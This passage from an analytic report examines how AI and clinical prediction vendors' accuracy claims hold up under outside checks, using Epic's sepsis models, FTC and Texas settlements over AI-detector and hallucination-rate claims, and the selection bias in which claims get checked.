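The journalists' account agrees with the city's own conclusion that the system was neither fair nor effective enough. The city made no false report. Its early tests were encouraging, but the pilot provided better evidence, and the city acted on it. A company in the same position could have published the successful correction and left out the pilot. Amsterdam would have found that harder, because it had announced the pilot in a public register and had to answer records requests.

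### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American company that supplies hospitals with electronic patient records, released a model to predict sepsis from those records. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

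Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on their own hospital's records from December 2018 to October 2019. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

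In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic had not made a mistake in its analysis and explained that the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals use to charge for treatment. He called this definition "imprecise". A billing code can record that a patient had sepsis during a stay, but it's a poor guide to when the sepsis began.

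Timing matters because the model counted antibiotics among its predictors, and doctors often order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. If a doctor orders them at noon and the patient's score rises at one o'clock, the score is correct but useless as a warning. A test that checks only whether a patient with a high score had sepsis at some point will still count this prediction as a success, while one that excludes scores recorded after sepsis began may not.

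Epic's sample of 405,000 encounters made random error tiny, but it could not have solved this problem because every encounter carried the same kind of label. A larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for the outside checks of the first model. At the low end, the model did slightly worse than guessing, and at the high end it separated high-risk patients from low-risk ones well. A hospital that relied only on Michigan's figure could therefore have been as wrong about how the model would perform on its own patients as one that relied on Epic's.

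### A self-report that held up

Epic released a second version in 2022. It used a different type of model, addressed the earlier criticisms of its method and let each hospital system adjust the model to its own past patients. In a video call in February 2025, Epic's staff told outside researchers that the model had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model at four US health systems, using 227,091 patient encounters recorded after each system had adopted it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which they called consistent with Epic's figures. It was above Epic's range at two of the four systems and below it at only one, by 0.01. Some of the researchers had also worked on the critical 2021 study, so they were unlikely to favour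 the company.

They also ran the first version silently on the same patients. Its AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second version beat it at every site, so the better results can't have come only from easier patients.

A hospital still needs more than the AUC to decide whether the model is useful. The researchers set the alert score at each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the study:

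| Health system | AUC | Alert score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the study for lack of an early blood count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Out of 1,000 patients at Michigan, about 41 would develop sepsis. The model would flag about 25 of them, along with about 163 patients who would not develop it. Staff would have to examine seven or eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If Michigan had set alerts to start at a score of 37, as Emory did, instead of 14, it would have had fewer false alarms but missed more cases.

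Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count isn't available yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. At Michigan, these patients were 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total. The researchers report the exclusion openly, but a hospital manager who read only the 60% figure would expect too much of the model.

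The figures also depend on what counts as a prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but the AUCs in the table treat each hospital visit as one case. When the researchers instead evaluated each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC at Michigan fell from 0.82 to 0.75. Both figures are correct, so a vendor and a critic could accurately quote different AUCs from the same data.

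The confirmation has limits. All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study can't show how well it works without that step. The alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the antibiotics and cultures that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. That is less likely because the researchers found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch. They did not test whether the model saves lives.

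According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. The older checks still apply to the organisations using the first version.

### Accuracy claims that regulators challenged

Consumer protection authorities can examine a company's claims even if it doesn't cooperate with researchers. The American company Workado sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had advertised an accuracy of 98%, while independent testing on general-purpose text found 53%. According to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, the claim covered "all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude.

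The FTC says Workado's model had been trained or adjusted to classify only academic writing, although the company said it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries. A detector could do very well on student essays and poorly on restaurant reviews. If the 98% came from a fair test on essays, it might have been accurate for essays, and the false claim would be that it applied to other writing too. The FTC didn't have to settle this, because it alleged that the claim was false, misleading or unsupported, any one of which would break the law.

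An FTC official called the tool "no better than a coin toss". That comparison is right if the test contained equal numbers of human and AI texts, but the FTC's announcement doesn't give the mix. An uneven mix would change what the overall accuracy means, as it does with LLM judges.

Workado settled, and the FTC's announcements include no reply from the company on the accuracy figures. The FTC later made the order final by a vote of 3 to 0. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its detectors unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the case and file compliance reports. The duty to keep evidence is especially useful because an investigator can later ask for the test behind a number.

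The case against Pieces Technologies is harder to judge. The company's software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, and at least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company put its rate of "critical" hallucinations at under 0.001% and its rate of "severe" ones at under one in 100,000, which is the same limit. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated and found that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals.

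Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. The company signed an agreement to disclose its products' accuracy properly, which carried no financial penalty. Calling the error rate "likely inaccurate" is a judgement rather than a measurement, so a hospital can't learn the true rate from it.

Pieces' claim of a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 would have been very hard to support in any case. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe errors, and someone would have to be able to recognise every severe error. Pieces had also developed the measures itself, and the rate depends heavily on which errors count as severe. If a wrong drug dose counts only when it could kill the patient, the rate will be far lower than if every wrong dose counts. A buyer needs to know the definition and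 the number of summaries to judge the claimed rate.

Both cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the evidence. They are good evidence that authorities found the companies' support for their claims inadequate. They are much weaker than the hospital studies as measurements of how well products worked, because readers can inspect the studies' methods and uncertainty.

### Telling a false report from one that did not carry over

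The best way to separate the two is to repeat the original test first and then change one thing at a time. These invented figures show how an outsider might investigate a vendor that reports an AUC of 0.80 when a hospital finds only 0.64:

| Test | AUC | What the outsider learns |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's patients and the vendor's definition of the disease | 0.80 | The vendor reported its result correctly |
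| The vendor's patients and the hospital's definition | 0.71 | The definition accounts for 0.09 of the gap |
| The hospital's patients and the hospital's definition | 0.64 | The change of patients accounts for the other 0.07 |

If the first test had given 0.70, the outsider would have found a reporting error, though not necessarily a deliberate one. Someone might have used the wrong file or tested the model on patients whose data it was trained on. Proving intent to deceive would require other evidence, such as emails or several unpublished tests with worse results.

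Outsiders can seldom carry out the first test because the vendor holds the data. Michigan's researchers compared Epic's figure with one from their own patients, using their own definition, so they couldn't tell from the gap alone how much was due to the patients and how much to the definition. The researcher's remark that Epic had not made a mistake is therefore valuable evidence, especially coming from a critic.

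A figure reported honestly can become misleading later. If a vendor learns of poor results at several hospitals but keeps advertising the original figure to new ones, it can no longer blame differences between patients. It should at least publish the range. For the first Epic model, publishing "0.47 to 0.83 in outside checks" instead of a single good figure would have shown buyers that they needed to test it themselves.

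These problems also need different remedies. Penalties and repeat checks, like those in Gujarat, can discourage false reports, but they do little about a model that works in one hospital and fails in the next. Such a model needs to be tested on local patients before use, which Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend even for the version whose figures they confirmed. In New York, many of the numbers may have been correct and published according to the rules, but they measured too little, and stricter penalties for false statements would not have changed that.

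### Why the checked cases are not typical

People often check claims because they already suspect them, so checked claims fail more often than claims in general. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 published claims about AI products are seriously overstated. Complaints lead outsiders to check 30 of these 100, but they check only 27 of the 900 accurate claims. More than half of the checks then find an overstatement, although only 10% of the claims are overstated. If journals and newspapers report all 30 overstatements but only nine of the 27 confirmations, 77% of the reported checks will have found an overstatement.

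Regulators add to this imbalance because they normally announce the cases they bring but not the companies they examined and took no action against. Finding only one confirmed self-report among the cases here therefore doesn't show that confirmation is rare. The second Epic model probably got a large independent study because so many hospitals used it and the first version had performed badly. Outsiders may never check a sound product that is little known and has no history of problems.

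Selection may also keep the worst claims out of the record, because outsiders need access to a product or its data, and the companies with most to hide may refuse it. Amsterdam had to answer a records request, but a private company with a similar fraud model could usually decline one. Many accurate claims may be missing too, so it's difficult to correct for selection even roughly.

The Cornell study came closest to a random sample, because the researchers chose employers by chance rather than in response to complaints. But it covered employers that tend to hire graduates of one university, and it measured whether they had posted an audit without checking that the audit was right.

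A regulator or research funder could better estimate how often published claims fail by drawing claims at random, paying to repeat each test and publishing every result, including confirmations. If five of 50 claims failed, the estimated failure rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 21%. That range is wide, but the sample would be a better guide to claims in general than a much larger set of cases that began with complaints. Organisations would have to agree to the repeat tests before the draw, or those with doubtful claims could drop out once chosen.
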